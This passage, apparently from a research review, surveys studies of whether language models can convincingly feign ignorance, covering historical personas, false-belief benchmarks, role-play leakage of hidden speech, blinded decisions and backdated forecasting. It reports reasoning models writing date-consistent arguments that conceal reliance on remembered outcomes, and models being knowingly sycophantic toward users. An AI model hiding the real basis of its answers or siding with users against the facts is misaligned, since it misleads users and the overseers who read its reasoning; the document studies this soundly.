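| Another group of real pupils | 2.6 | 0.90 |

Removing information brought the score much closer to the pupils' than the instruction did, as expected if the argument against is right. But removing information alone did not reproduce their item profile. Random guessing matched that profile better than GPT-5.4 did with only an instruction, probably because questions with several boxes to tick are hard for both guessers and children.

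Even when a model mentions no modern facts, its modern knowledge can influence how it reasons in ways that are difficult to notice. Underwood and colleagues give the example of an 1888 medical textbook that names the "real cause" of blood flow, where a modern model wrote "primary driver". Both words existed in 1888, but the phrase was rare before 1960, and it allows for other causes where the textbook allows only one.

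That influence can also be useful, since a system that knows the right answer can more easily identify why a wrong one is tempting. Underwood and colleagues suggest that the first convincing historical chatbots may come from models that reflect more on their own answers, rather than from models that lack modern knowledge. In their tests, reasoning models could often recognise a better answer than the one they had produced. When shown their own poor answers alongside real historical ones, the models picked the real one 71% to 84% of the time.

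The distinction between what a model says and what it knows matters less if the knowledge doesn't affect its answer. Karvonen's chess model won 16.7% of games that began with 20 random moves. Adding the skill vector raised this to 43.2%, so the model had more ability than it was showing. Karvonen suggests that the random moves led it to predict the play of weak players. If so, text in the prompt can suppress a model's ability without removing it, although a record of bad moves differs from an instruction to play badly.

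Descriptions in a prompt can affect the content of an answer as well as its wording. When Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the wrong historical setting for each question, its score for writing period passages fell from 68.0 to 54.3, and its score for knowledge and inference fell from 93.1 to 85.9. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* uses dates to test a separate question, whether instructions can keep a particular piece of knowledge out of an answer.

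### A physicist of 1900

The two arguments lead to different predictions about a modern model told to answer as a physicist of 1900. The ideal comparison is an equally capable model trained only on text from before 1900, which would be truly ignorant of later physics. Suppose both take a test that mixes questions physicists could answer in 1900 with questions they could not:

| | Prediction of the argument for | Prediction of the argument against |
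|---|---|---|
| Score | The modern model scores about the same as the pre-1900 model | The modern model scores higher |
| Item profile | It misses the questions that depend on later discoveries, whether famous or obscure | It misses questions about relativity and other famous discoveries, but gets obscure later ones right |
| Individual answers | It gives the wrong answers that seemed best in 1900 | Its wrong answers lean towards modern physics or repeat famous historical mistakes |

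Questions about famous mistakes are a poor test of this ability. Many physicists in 1900 would have said that the Sun stays hot by slowly contracting under its own gravity, but a modern model can give that answer because histories of science describe it. A better test would ask about mistakes from 1900 that never became well known.

Models trained only on old text exist, but they are far from ideal comparisons. GPT-1900 has 3.3 billion parameters, and its standard version includes some later data, so its developer also trained a stricter one, described in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. Another version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, received further training on observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, so it is a poor baseline for ignorance of later physics. The cutoff also needs care, because *GPT-1905*, trained on text from before 1905, already has information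 about Planck's early work, though not about special relativity or the photon.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, measured the probabilities that models trained on old text assigned to descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. These models assigned lower probabilities to events after their cutoffs, while a modern model showed no such drop. Their own model, with a cutoff of 1913, still showed knowledge of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which they traced to a periodical that the library had catalogued under the year it began.

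GPT-1900's low ability is a bigger problem for the comparison. Luo and colleagues found that it answered 36.7% of easy school science questions correctly, compared with 77.4% for a modern model of similar size. It would therefore miss many questions that a real physicist of 1900 could answer. A modern model playing that physicist might score higher only because it is better at physics, not because knowledge from after 1900 leaked into its answers.

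The closest large test is the one by Underwood and colleagues, although it covers writing of many kinds from 1831 to 1930 and not physics in particular. It has 866 questions, mostly with answers from historical texts, and each question describes the kind of writer to imitate. They compared modern models with Talkie-1930, which has 13 billion parameters and which *Introducing talkie* describes as trained on English text from before 1931. The scores below measure how well freely written answers fit the question and the period:

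| | GPT-6 Astra | Talkie-1930, conversational version |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and inference | 96.1 | 22.6 |
| Writing period passages | 71.4 | 32.9 |
| Matching the style of the date | 99.3 | 87.7 |

GPT-6 Astra did much better here despite its modern knowledge, which supports the argument for expecting the ability. Prompting has also improved quickly. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reported that readers found fewer than two thirds of such prompted passages plausible. But the knowledge scores also depend on general ability. Some questions should be declined because people of the time could not have answered them, and a model can do that by remembering when a discovery was made. GPT-6 Astra's passages still fell short of the 90 points that real ones average. Underwood and colleagues found that modern models exaggerate the past, for instance by adding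 "thees" and "thous" where they don't belong. People pretending not to know the answer in Hangman similarly overused common letters.

The result reversed when Underwood and colleagues measured the probability that models gave to real historical answers. They could do this only for models with public weights, which excluded GPT-6 Astra. Talkie-1930 gave the real passage a higher probability than the false alternatives on 24.9% of the period-writing questions, compared with 13.6% for a model of the same size trained on web text. This favours the argument against expecting the ability at the level of individual answers. However, much of the difference may come from style, because modern phrasing in a long answer can affect its probability more than the content does.

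## Tracking what a less informed person knows

*Theory of mind* is the capacity to work out what others know, believe and want, and to predict what they will do. In tests of this capacity, a model usually has to set aside only one fact that a character in a short story has missed. In this respect the tests are easier than playing a physicist of 1900, which requires the model to set aside more than a century of science.

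The best-known of these tests is the false-belief test, and the stories about Maxi's chocolate and Vicki's violin are versions of it. In another version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. To answer correctly that Sally will look in the basket, a reader has to use her outdated belief, which is the target state, rather than the marble's actual location.

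### Do models pass false-belief tests?

In February 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved 93% of false-belief tasks, about as many as a nine-year-old (*A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement*, 2026). The same month, Tomer Ullman objected that the model might be relying on familiar stories. In one standard story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and expects chocolate. Ullman altered such stories so that the character was no longer misled, for instance by making the bag transparent. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes many cases in which GPT-3.5 passed the original version but did not attribute a different belief to the character in the altered one.

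Memorisation was a plausible explanation because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the tests and their answers are all over the internet. For a later study, an assistant who did not know Kosinski's hypothesis wrote forty new tasks. GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as a six-year-old. Other researchers then generated stories in which characters come and go, talk and move objects, and searched for the ones that were hardest for models. GPT-4o was right 9% of the time on these stories, and Llama-3.1-70B was never right.

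People, like models, are sensitive to wording. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* reports that both were more likely to attribute a false belief when the story said "John thinks" than when it said "John looks in". Only 34% of the 41 models it covers, all with public weights, responded to what a story implied about a character's knowledge.

By 2026, the basic Sally-Anne test was too easy for leading models. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026), six models averaged 99.7% on Sally-Anne questions about newly generated stories. Longer conversations are still harder for models than for people. *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports a new run of FANToM, a benchmark of conversations that people join and leave partway through. A model passes an item only if it correctly answers every question about who knows what. GPT-4 passed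 12.3% in 2023 and GPT-5.5 passed 67.4%, compared with 87.5% for people. Some of the remaining gap comes from flaws in the test. In one conversation, Collin greets Nina as Elena, and the answer key marks a model wrong for concluding that Collin thinks Nina knows what he told Elena.

The question of how models pass now has a partial answer too. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, examined the 1,920 attention heads of Qwen2.5-14B, which are components that pass information between parts of a text. They copied each head's output from one prompt into a closely matched one and measured how far the model's answer moved. They did this with three kinds of prompt:

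- stories about a person who misses a change
- stories about a photograph that shows how things were before a change
- Python code in which a copied list keeps its old values after the original changes

Mostly the same attention heads responded to the mismatch between old and new in all three cases, and the patterns of effects correlated at 0.76 to 0.90. Adding a signal taken from the photograph stories shifted the model's answers about beliefs slightly more than adding one from the belief stories.

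The model therefore seems to rely on a general mechanism for detecting when a record no longer matches the world. The Python code has none of the wording of Sally-Anne stories, which is evidence against simple memorisation of them. Such a mechanism may be enough for modelling someone who has missed one fact, though it is not evidence of any special understanding of minds.

### Stating and applying

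A model can correctly state what a character knows and still fail to use that information. For *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) used language models to generate 3,600 two-sentence stories and kept only the 1,147 that three human annotators approved. In one story, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in the supermarket and walks to the cashier, but the chips inside are mouldy. The model is then asked whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and, if she pays, whether that was reasonable.

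The latest version of the study covers 21 models. Each question has two options, so guessing would score 50%:

| Percentage correct | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

A score of 15.3% is far worse than guessing, so GPT-4o was making a systematic error. It judged Mary as if she had known about the mould, much as people with hindsight bias judge a decision by its outcome. The way the stories are written may explain part of the error, since a story this short would hardly mention mould unless it affected what happened next. It can't be the whole explanation, because Gu and colleagues found that people answered the three questions more consistently than the models did.

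Models scored much higher when reminded of their own answer to the awareness question, although the reminder added nothing to what they had already worked out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgment. GPT-4o also improved, but only to 42.2% on judgment.

Telling GPT-4o to think step by step raised its behaviour score less, from 49.5% to 62.8%. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o's reasoning covered the danger at some length but left out how the neighbour could know about the snake. Its answer was that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control.

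Ackerman found a similar gap when models had to act. In a text game, players watch objects move between containers and sometimes leave the room. A model then learns which player will have to name the contents of one container, and it can tell or ask a player something, or pass. Telling or asking loses half a point, so telling a teammate improves the score only if the teammate is wrong. When capable models had to distinguish a teammate's true belief from a false one without written reasoning, they chose correctly 64.3% of the time. Always giving the same response would score 50%. When Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew, the same models scored 97.4%.

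The same models did even worse at recognising their own ignorance. When the model's character had left the room and might have missed a change, the model should have asked its teammate. The models scored 53.2% on this task, close to chance, and only 61.5% when asked directly whether they knew the answer. Written reasoning brought the best models to near-perfect scores on every task.

### False beliefs in the first person

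If a user says "I believe that the Sun goes round the Earth" and then asks "Do I believe that the Sun goes round the Earth?", the answer is plainly yes, even though the belief is false. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 models on questions of this kind. The models answered 54.4% correctly when the belief was in the first person and 80.7% when it belonged to someone else.

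The published version covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one. Their accuracy fell by only 1.6% when a third person's belief was false. Older models had about as much trouble with false first-person beliefs, but their accuracy also fell by 15.5% when a third person's belief was false.

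The newer models could evidently distinguish a belief from the facts, since they did so when the belief was Mary's. When the user stated a belief in the first person, they tended to correct the user instead of answering the question, most likely because their training as assistants rewards correcting a user's mistakes. That tendency would also interfere with playing a less informed person, because the model would have to leave some mistakes uncorrected.

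### Characters who repeat what they could not hear

SimpleToM uses closed questions about a character. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) tested what models say when they play a character. In a typical scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. The model plays a character who does not speak Spanish, and a companion asks what the mechanics said. The model's input includes the Spanish sentence and a list of the languages the character speaks. Game software also often gives a model the full state of a scene and then has it speak as one person in it.

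A character who mentions the warehouse might just be guessing. Zhang therefore wrote 480 scenes, each with a twin that changes only the hidden object and place. For each reply, the score is

D = I(target) − I(foil)

where I(target) is 1 if the reply names the object or place in its own scene and 0 otherwise, and I(foil) is the same for the object or place in the twin. Suppose the hidden place is the basement in one scene and the church in its twin. A character who guesses "the basement" both times scores 1 and −1, which averages 0. A character who uses the hidden sentence scores 1 both times. The average of D over all scenes, in percentage points, is the rate of leakage above guessing.

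Across eleven models with public weights, leakage was 66.7 points for speech in a language the model's character did not know and 72.2 points for English speech the character could not hear. No model scored below 45 points in either case. One character said it couldn't understand a word and then added, "Something about the parking lot, though." In separate calls, Zhang asked the models whether the character could understand or hear the speech. Ten of the eleven answered correctly for at least 87% of the foreign-language scenes, and nine did so for the unheard speech. Leakage was still 68.4 points when Zhang counted only the foreign-language scenes for which the model had answered correctly.

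The companion's question accounted for only part of the leakage. Leakage was 81.7 points when the companion asked what the others had said and 52.7 points when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it. In further scenes with newly invented characters, models also leaked hidden actions (60.6 points) and private messages (72.0 points).

Hidden facts also affected what characters did. When four of the models chose which of two places a character would search, moving the hidden object to one of them made the character 49 to 63 points more likely to search there. Adults in Birch and Bloom's violin experiment shifted their estimates by 11 points, but the comparison is only rough because they gave probabilities instead of making a choice.

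Zhang also tested six proprietary models at their lowest reasoning settings. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 never exceeded 1 point in the main conditions, Claude Opus 5.5 reached at most 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at most 9.0. When the character could hear and understand the speech, all five still repeated it about 99% of the time, so they were not just refusing to answer. Only Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored higher, reaching 26.0 points for foreign speech when the scene gave only the list of languages.

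### Format, size and reasoning

Some of the models that kept to the boundary did so only in a particular format. Zhang took a plain version of the unheard-speech scenes and replaced four features with those of the original experiment: the general instructions, the character description, the layout of the scene data and the wording of the question. The hidden fact and the character's inability to hear it stayed the same. Leakage changed as follows:

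| | Plain format | All four features replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9 | 78 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6 | 67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.5 | 13 |
| Other four proprietary models | 0 | 0 to 1 |

Changing one feature was sometimes enough to raise a model's score substantially. Changing the layout of the scene data raised Gemma-4-31B from 0 to about 62 points, and changing the character description raised Qwen3.8-27B from 9 to 68. Neither change alone affected Gemini 3.1 Pro.

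Leakage rose with model size in both families that Zhang compared. In Qwen3.5 it rose from 13.9 points at 0.8 billion parameters to 82.7 at 9 billion, and in Gemma-4 from 12.8 for a very small version to 69.7 at 12 billion. Zhang did not test why. A likely explanation is that leaking takes some ability. The model has to understand the Spanish sentence, connect it with the companion's question and work it into a reply. Very small models may often fail at one of these steps. If so, they should also often fail to repeat speech that their characters are allowed to understand.

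Withholding the sentence is another ability that may develop later. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma leaked 45.7 points, less than the 12-billion-parameter one, and only 3.1 points when the scene data included a direct statement that the character had not understood.

Raising Claude Sonnet 5.5's reasoning effort from low to high cut its leak rate for foreign speech from 26.0 to 3.0 points. It still repeated the speech every time when the character spoke the language, so the extra reasoning made it more selective, not just less likely to repeat speech in general. Reasoning may have helped in the same way as the reminders in SimpleToM, by putting the character's ignorance into words before the model answered.

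Turning on reasoning did not help most of the models with public weights. Across seven of them, it left the leakage of foreign speech unchanged and lowered the leakage of unheard speech by 8.5 points, almost entirely because Qwen3.8-27B fell from 73 to 18. GLM-4.7-Flash once wrote in its reasoning that two people were gossiping "in a language he doesn't understand", but its character still said where the wallet was.

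More reasoning can also lower accuracy on harder problems. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o3 on stories with up to four levels of belief about belief, such as what Anne thinks Sally thinks. o3's accuracy was 83.8% at the lowest reasoning effort and 69.3% at the highest.

### Why filtering works better than instruction

Zhang suggests that models leak because of how fiction is written. Novels often translate foreign speech for the reader and report what a character failed to notice, so models are used to continuing a scene with full knowledge of it. One result that fits this explanation is that models leaked only 6 points less when Zhang asked them to write the character's line as the author of the scene than when they played the character.

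Instructions leave the hidden sentence in the input, where it can influence the reply. Telling the model that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand lowered leakage by about 20 points, from above 80. Asking the model to list what the character could perceive and then answer from that list cut leakage by 64.7%, but some models put the hidden fact in the list. GLM-4.7-Flash did so 91% of the time when the hidden fact was in foreign speech.

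Having models rewrite the scene from the character's point of view also caused the opposite problem, in which they often removed things the character was allowed to know. For example, Qwen3.8-27B reduced a Japanese sentence to "Casey says something in Japanese" even for a character who spoke Japanese.

The reliable method was to filter the input before the model saw it. Software used the game's records to replace each hidden event with whatever the character could observe, such as Alex appearing to put something away. Average leakage across the models with public weights fell from 60.7 points to zero, and characters used permitted information as often as before. The filter works because the model never sees the hidden fact, so it doesn't have to identify it, keep it separate from what the character knows and invent a reply without it.

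A filter needs accurate records of who perceived what, and it can't remove anything from a model's weights. *Staying In Character* (2026) describes a similar system that supplies only the facts a character in a novel could know. But if the novel was in the training data, the model's weights may still contain the rest of the plot.

*CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can track what a character knows, using 40 real and fictional characters. It first asked whether the character knew of something outside its world, such as a modern invention, and then asked a factual question about it, with "I cannot answer that question" as one of five options. GPT-5.5 recognised the limit of the character's knowledge 86.9% of the time but chose that option only 45.2% of the time. The multiple-choice format may exaggerate the problem because it encourages factual answers.

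### Missing or unreliably applied

These failures may occur because models lack some of the reasoning needed to predict behaviour from a recognised belief, or because they have that reasoning but apply it inconsistently. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tried to separate these explanations using three fairly small models. On SimpleToM, Llama-3.1-8B recognised what characters knew in 99.4% of cases but predicted their behaviour correctly in only 28.9%. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised this to 63.2% without changing its weights.

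Some of Saxena and colleagues' other results suggest a missing capacity. Showing Llama a related question with its answer raised its behaviour score to 66.0% but lowered its judgment score from 26.2% to 14.0%, so it may have been copying a pattern of answers. On a benchmark about beliefs that change over several scenes, the researchers gave the models a table of each character's correct mental states, but GPT-oss-20B still scored 14.5%, roughly what it would get by guessing among seven or eight options. They conclude that some of the competence is recoverable, and leave open whether the remaining errors reflect a missing capacity.

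An experiment in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) gives some support to the other explanation. In one story, a power surge heats a potter's kiln overnight without her noticing. A model said she believed the kiln was hot, but answered correctly after researchers altered its internal activity. The model may already have represented the potter's belief without using it, although the intervention could also have changed the answer directly.

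When larger models fail with a single hidden fact, the better explanation is that they have the ability but apply it unreliably. Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed only its own earlier answer to predict behaviour almost perfectly, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed only more time to reason. Gemma-4-31B could withhold all the speech its character had not heard while still passing on the speech it had, so a general inability to withhold information does not explain its failure in another format.

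Gemma may have learned a habit tied to one format rather than a general capacity. This distinction matters less in practice than in theory, because either way a good result in one format is weak evidence about the next. A developer who tested Gemini 3.1 Pro only in the plain format would have seen no leakage and missed the 21 points of leakage in the other format.

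## Answering as if a fact or a period were unknown

Filtering stopped the role-play leaks because the model never received the hidden fact. Researchers can similarly delete information from the prompt to see how the model answers without it, then compare those answers with the ones it gives when it has the information but is asked to answer as if it didn't. For knowledge in the weights, such as everything that happened in a given year, they need a substitute for this comparison, and the results are harder to interpret.

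### Decisions without race or gender

Christian and Mazor used 65 decision scenarios in which yes is always the better outcome for the person concerned. Two genders and four races give eight versions of each scenario, or 520 prompts. Another 65 prompts omit race and gender and call the person "they". The researchers generated every version from a template because the older dataset they adapted contained stray differences between versions, such as describing a 60-year-old military recruit as "elderly" if she was white and "young" if she was Black. They tested GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, neither of which is close to the current frontier.

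They measured each answer in *logits*, here the natural logarithm of the odds of yes against no:

response = ln(P(yes) / P(no))

A response of 0 means that yes and no are equally likely, and each further logit multiplies the odds of yes by about 2.7. If a model says yes with a probability of 73% in the blinded version (1 logit) and 27% when it sees race and gender (−1 logit), the two answers are 2 logits apart. The table shows the average distance from the blinded answer, whatever its direction:

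| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Do not discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Say what you would have decided without knowing them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| Answer only from a rewritten scenario without them | 7.25 | 3.81 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from those of the truly ignorant model, and explicitly asking the model to simulate ignorance moved them furthest. In the last row, the conversation contained both the full scenario and a redacted one, and the model had to imagine that it had never seen the full one.

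A distance of 9.24 logits corresponds to a factor of about 10,000 in the odds. A shift that large does not always reverse a decision, since moving from 5 to 14 logits only makes a nearly certain yes more certain. But Christian and Mazor found that asking the model what it would have decided made a yes much more likely, particularly in scenarios where the blinded model would have said no. Some of this effect may come from the wording, because the blinded prompts contained no hypothetical question, and such a question could itself make a yes more likely.

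The instructions partly reduced the models' average preference for some groups. A model can therefore treat groups more equally and still be worse at reproducing its own blinded decisions. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 at first favoured male applicants by 0.67 logits. When asked what it would have decided without knowing race or gender, it favoured female applicants by 1.95 logits. It may have overcorrected for a bias it expected to have.

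### Asking a blinded copy

Unlike a person, a model can consult a copy of itself that lacks the information. Christian and Mazor gave both models a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model and returns its answer. GPT-4.1 used the tool 24% of the time when told to ignore race and gender, and 35% of the time when asked what it would have decided without them. It never stated race or gender outright in its messages to the copy, though some revealed gender through "he" or "she".

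The researchers then gave the models the copy's answer to a properly redacted prompt. Both models mostly adopted it, which brought their answers closer to the blinded ones than any of the instructions, or no instruction, had. This works because the copy actually lacks the information, so the model doesn't have to simulate not knowing it.

Christian and Mazor also tested sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. They wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates with different standards of cleanliness, and gave the model both parties' accounts, changing only which account was the user's. GPT-4.1's support for an account was 9.34 logits higher when it was the user's, and Qwen's was 16.10 logits higher. Telling GPT-4.1 to answer as if it did not know which party was the user left a significant bias. Telling it not to be sycophantic biased it against the user by 5.94 logits.

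A blinded copy, which saw only labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q", again helped. But GPT-4.1 followed the copy's verdict more often when it favoured the user (83% of the time) than when it favoured the other party (76%). For Qwen the figures were 94% and 89%. Christian and Mazor conclude that both models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic".

In these cases the model had access to its blinded answer, so it did not fail because it couldn't work that answer out. It is less clear that the model recognized it was being unfair. It may have weighed the copy's verdict against its own view of the dispute, which already favoured the user.

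### Forecasting from a pretended date

Researchers who test forecasting would like to use past events, because the outcomes are available at once. Since a model may remember those outcomes, some researchers tell it to answer as of an earlier date. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, the pretended date was 1 January 2023. Of the questions, 201 were about outcomes from before the earliest knowledge cutoff of any of the nine models, and 276 about outcomes from after the latest. (These add up to 477, although the paper also gives the total as 470.)

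The paper measures accuracy with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (p − y)²

A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The models averaged about 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones. The instruction made their forecasts on the earlier questions worse, as intended, but closed only 48% of the gap. It closed 91% for business questions and 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because models better remember heavily covered events such as elections and wars.

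Reading the models' reasoning would not have revealed the problem. When the three models trained for reasoning wrote out their steps, 98.8% of the texts contained no reference to anything after the pretended date. Yet these models did better on the earlier questions by 0.097, compared with 0.067 for the other six. The paper suggests that their training rewarded both obedience and correct answers, which taught them to write arguments that kept to the pretended date but led to an outcome they remembered. Another possible explanation is that they remember more outcomes than the other models, and three models are too few to tell which is right.

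Some leaks were obvious. Gemini-2.5-Flash gave a 100% probability that a new country would join NATO in 2023, citing the Turkish and Hungarian ratifications.

### Are the later questions simply harder?

The later questions may have been harder because they were about events further from the pretended date. From January 2023, an event in early 2024 is about a year away, and one in 2025 is at least two years away. A model that followed the instruction perfectly might therefore still do worse on the later questions.

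Human forecasters on Metaculus found the two groups of questions about equally hard, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243 in the first two weeks after each question opened. This is good evidence that the questions themselves were similarly difficult, but it doesn't settle the problem of distance in time, because these people were forecasting from the day a question opened, not from January 2023.

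The paper's best answer comes from comparing two models on the same questions, all from the last quarter of 2024. GPT-5.1's training data ended in September 2024, so it could not have known the outcomes. According to the paper, DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff was in December 2024 or January 2025, so it could have known most of them. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. On questions that neither could have known, DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse, at 0.23 against 0.21, so its better score on the 2024 questions is not just due to better forecasting.

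If DeepSeek-V3.2 had learned the outcomes in training, the comparison shows that difficulty can't explain the whole gap. It can't show how much of the average gap across nine models comes from leakage, because it covers only one pair and one quarter. The main text also omits the number of questions and a margin of error. DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff is uncertain too. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that its developer hasn't published a cutoff, and on their financial questions its knowledge ended in the third quarter of 2024, as GPT-5's did. It may have learned more about the news than about share prices in late 2024, though this is a guess.

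The objection applies less to Qian and colleagues' own experiment. They collected 2,226 facts about US inflation, interest rates, share prices and similar figures from 1999 to 2026, and asked models to pick each figure from a few options. In one version, the prompt sets the date to the end of the previous month, for example by telling the model to assume it is 31 May 2023 and predict inflation for June. The gap between the assumed date and the month being predicted is therefore always about a month. The accuracy scores exclude figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value, and guessing would score about 27%.

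When told to answer as if it were an earlier date, GPT-5 chose correctly 83% of the time for months before its knowledge ended and 39% of the time for months afterwards, so it failed to set aside what it knew. The instruction cut the share of answers in which it claimed to already know the outcome from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. When told that it was the end of 2020, it said it did not know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then predicted the exact price, $55.51.

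This strongly supports the premise that instructions control a model's output but not its stored knowledge. Listing answer options may make the leak look larger than it would be in open forecasting, because a model may recognise a listed price that it could not recall. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) also reports signs of leakage in a newer model, GPT-5.5, around its cutoff.

### What a prompt can suppress

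Prompts work much better when the question asks directly about the thing to forget. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, told models that their knowledge ended on a certain date and then tested three kinds of knowledge:

- facts, such as who is president of the United States
- word meanings, such as what "TikTok" meant around 2010
- consequences of later events, such as the year of the Tokyo Olympics for someone in 2018, who would not know that the pandemic would delay them from 2020 to 2021

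Three models without special training in reasoning gave the older answer, or moved towards it, in about 82.5% of cases for facts, 70.0% for word meanings and 19.2% for consequences. To answer the Olympics question, a model has to notice that the date it remembers depends on the pandemic, although the question never mentions it. Models trained for reasoning did this far more often. The table gives the success rates for one of the two prompts:

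| Percentage successful | Facts | Word meanings | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.6 | 57.8 | 15.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 84.1 | 66.7 | 72.3 |
| GPT-4o | 85.5 | 74.6 | 14.4 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 89.9 | 56.8 | 47.8 |

Reasoning models had the larger leaks in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, so the two studies seem to conflict, probably because their tasks differ. A model can reason to 2020 from the fact that the Olympics take place every four years, but no such rule gives the probability that someone in January 2023 would have assigned to a ceasefire. Similarly, people were better at pretending not to know in Battleship, where they could reason their way to a guess, than in Hangman.

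Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, improved on the plain instruction by having the model write two short sentences before its answer. In one, which they call Self-Recall, the model restates its cutoff. In the other, Question-Recall, it lists relevant facts from before the cutoff with their years. On the questions about consequences, the two together raised the share of correct answers as follows:

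| Percentage correct | Plain instruction | "Let's think step by step" | Both recall sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39.0 | 32.6 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4o | 50.5 | 25.1 | 66.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6 | 61.2 | 70.2 |

These scores cannot be compared with Gao and colleagues' because Asai and colleagues kept only the questions that every model answered correctly without a cutoff. The gains in the table are 9 to 20 points. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step halved its score, perhaps because free reasoning brings up later facts that the model then uses. The recall sentences leave less room for this. On direct questions about facts, the gains were smaller, and gpt-oss-120b got slightly worse.

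Asai and colleagues also built a test from 900 wars, battles and other events since the thirteenth century. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a cutoff up to nine years before each event and asked whether an event of that name had ever occurred. The recall sentences raised its average score from 72.0% to 89.5%. But the correct answer under a cutoff was always no, so a model that answered no every time would have scored 100%. A better test would include events from before the cutoff, to check that the model still answers yes to those.

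### Training a model to keep to a date

Training can make models follow the instruction more closely. In *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) had two Qwen models predict share returns, athletes' salaries and court rulings as of a given date, and list their evidence with a date for each item. If any of a model's several answers to a question cited evidence from after the pretended date, the reward depended only on how few such items each answer contained. If none did, the reward depended mainly on accuracy. The share of evidence from after the date fell from 2–13% with a plain instruction to 0.6–3.7% after training.

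This measure counts only the evidence that a model cites, but *Simulated Ignorance Fails* found that a model's predictions can rely heavily on later knowledge even when its reasoning mentions none. The training could make this hidden reliance worse, because a model that remembers an outcome gets the full reward if it predicts that outcome and cites only older evidence.

After training, the smaller model's rankings of five companies by their share returns over the following six months had an average correlation of 0.25 with the real rankings. The untrained version scored −0.05 on returns from after its knowledge cutoff. Zhang and Stadie take the difference as evidence of real forecasting skill, but memory would also explain it. Testing the trained model on returns from after its cutoff would help to separate the two explanations.

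### Ignorance without pretence

The alternative is to use a model that never learned the information. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built chat models, each trained only on text from before a fixed date. The models' forecasts can't draw on later outcomes if the training texts are dated correctly. He, Lv and colleagues describe the models' accuracy as a conservative lower bound on how predictable events are, since a stronger model with the same cutoff date could presumably do better.

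So far these models are too weak to serve as a standard of true ignorance against which to judge a frontier model's imitation of it. According to Luo and colleagues, the largest in the families with yearly cutoffs from 2000 to 2024 has 4 billion parameters. Qian and colleagues tested eleven small models, including some by He and colleagues, on their financial facts. The models scored between 25% and 29%, about what guessing would give, on facts from before their cutoffs as well as after.

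It is also hard to keep modern text out of old text. Luo and colleagues mention a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that still writes "Digitized by Google", a phrase it picked up from scanned books. Fine-tuning a modern model on old text is no substitute for training only on old text, because the modern knowledge stays in the weights. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese, makes this point about MonadGPT, a modern model fine-tuned in this way, and says that MonadGPT has no cutoff in the proper sense.

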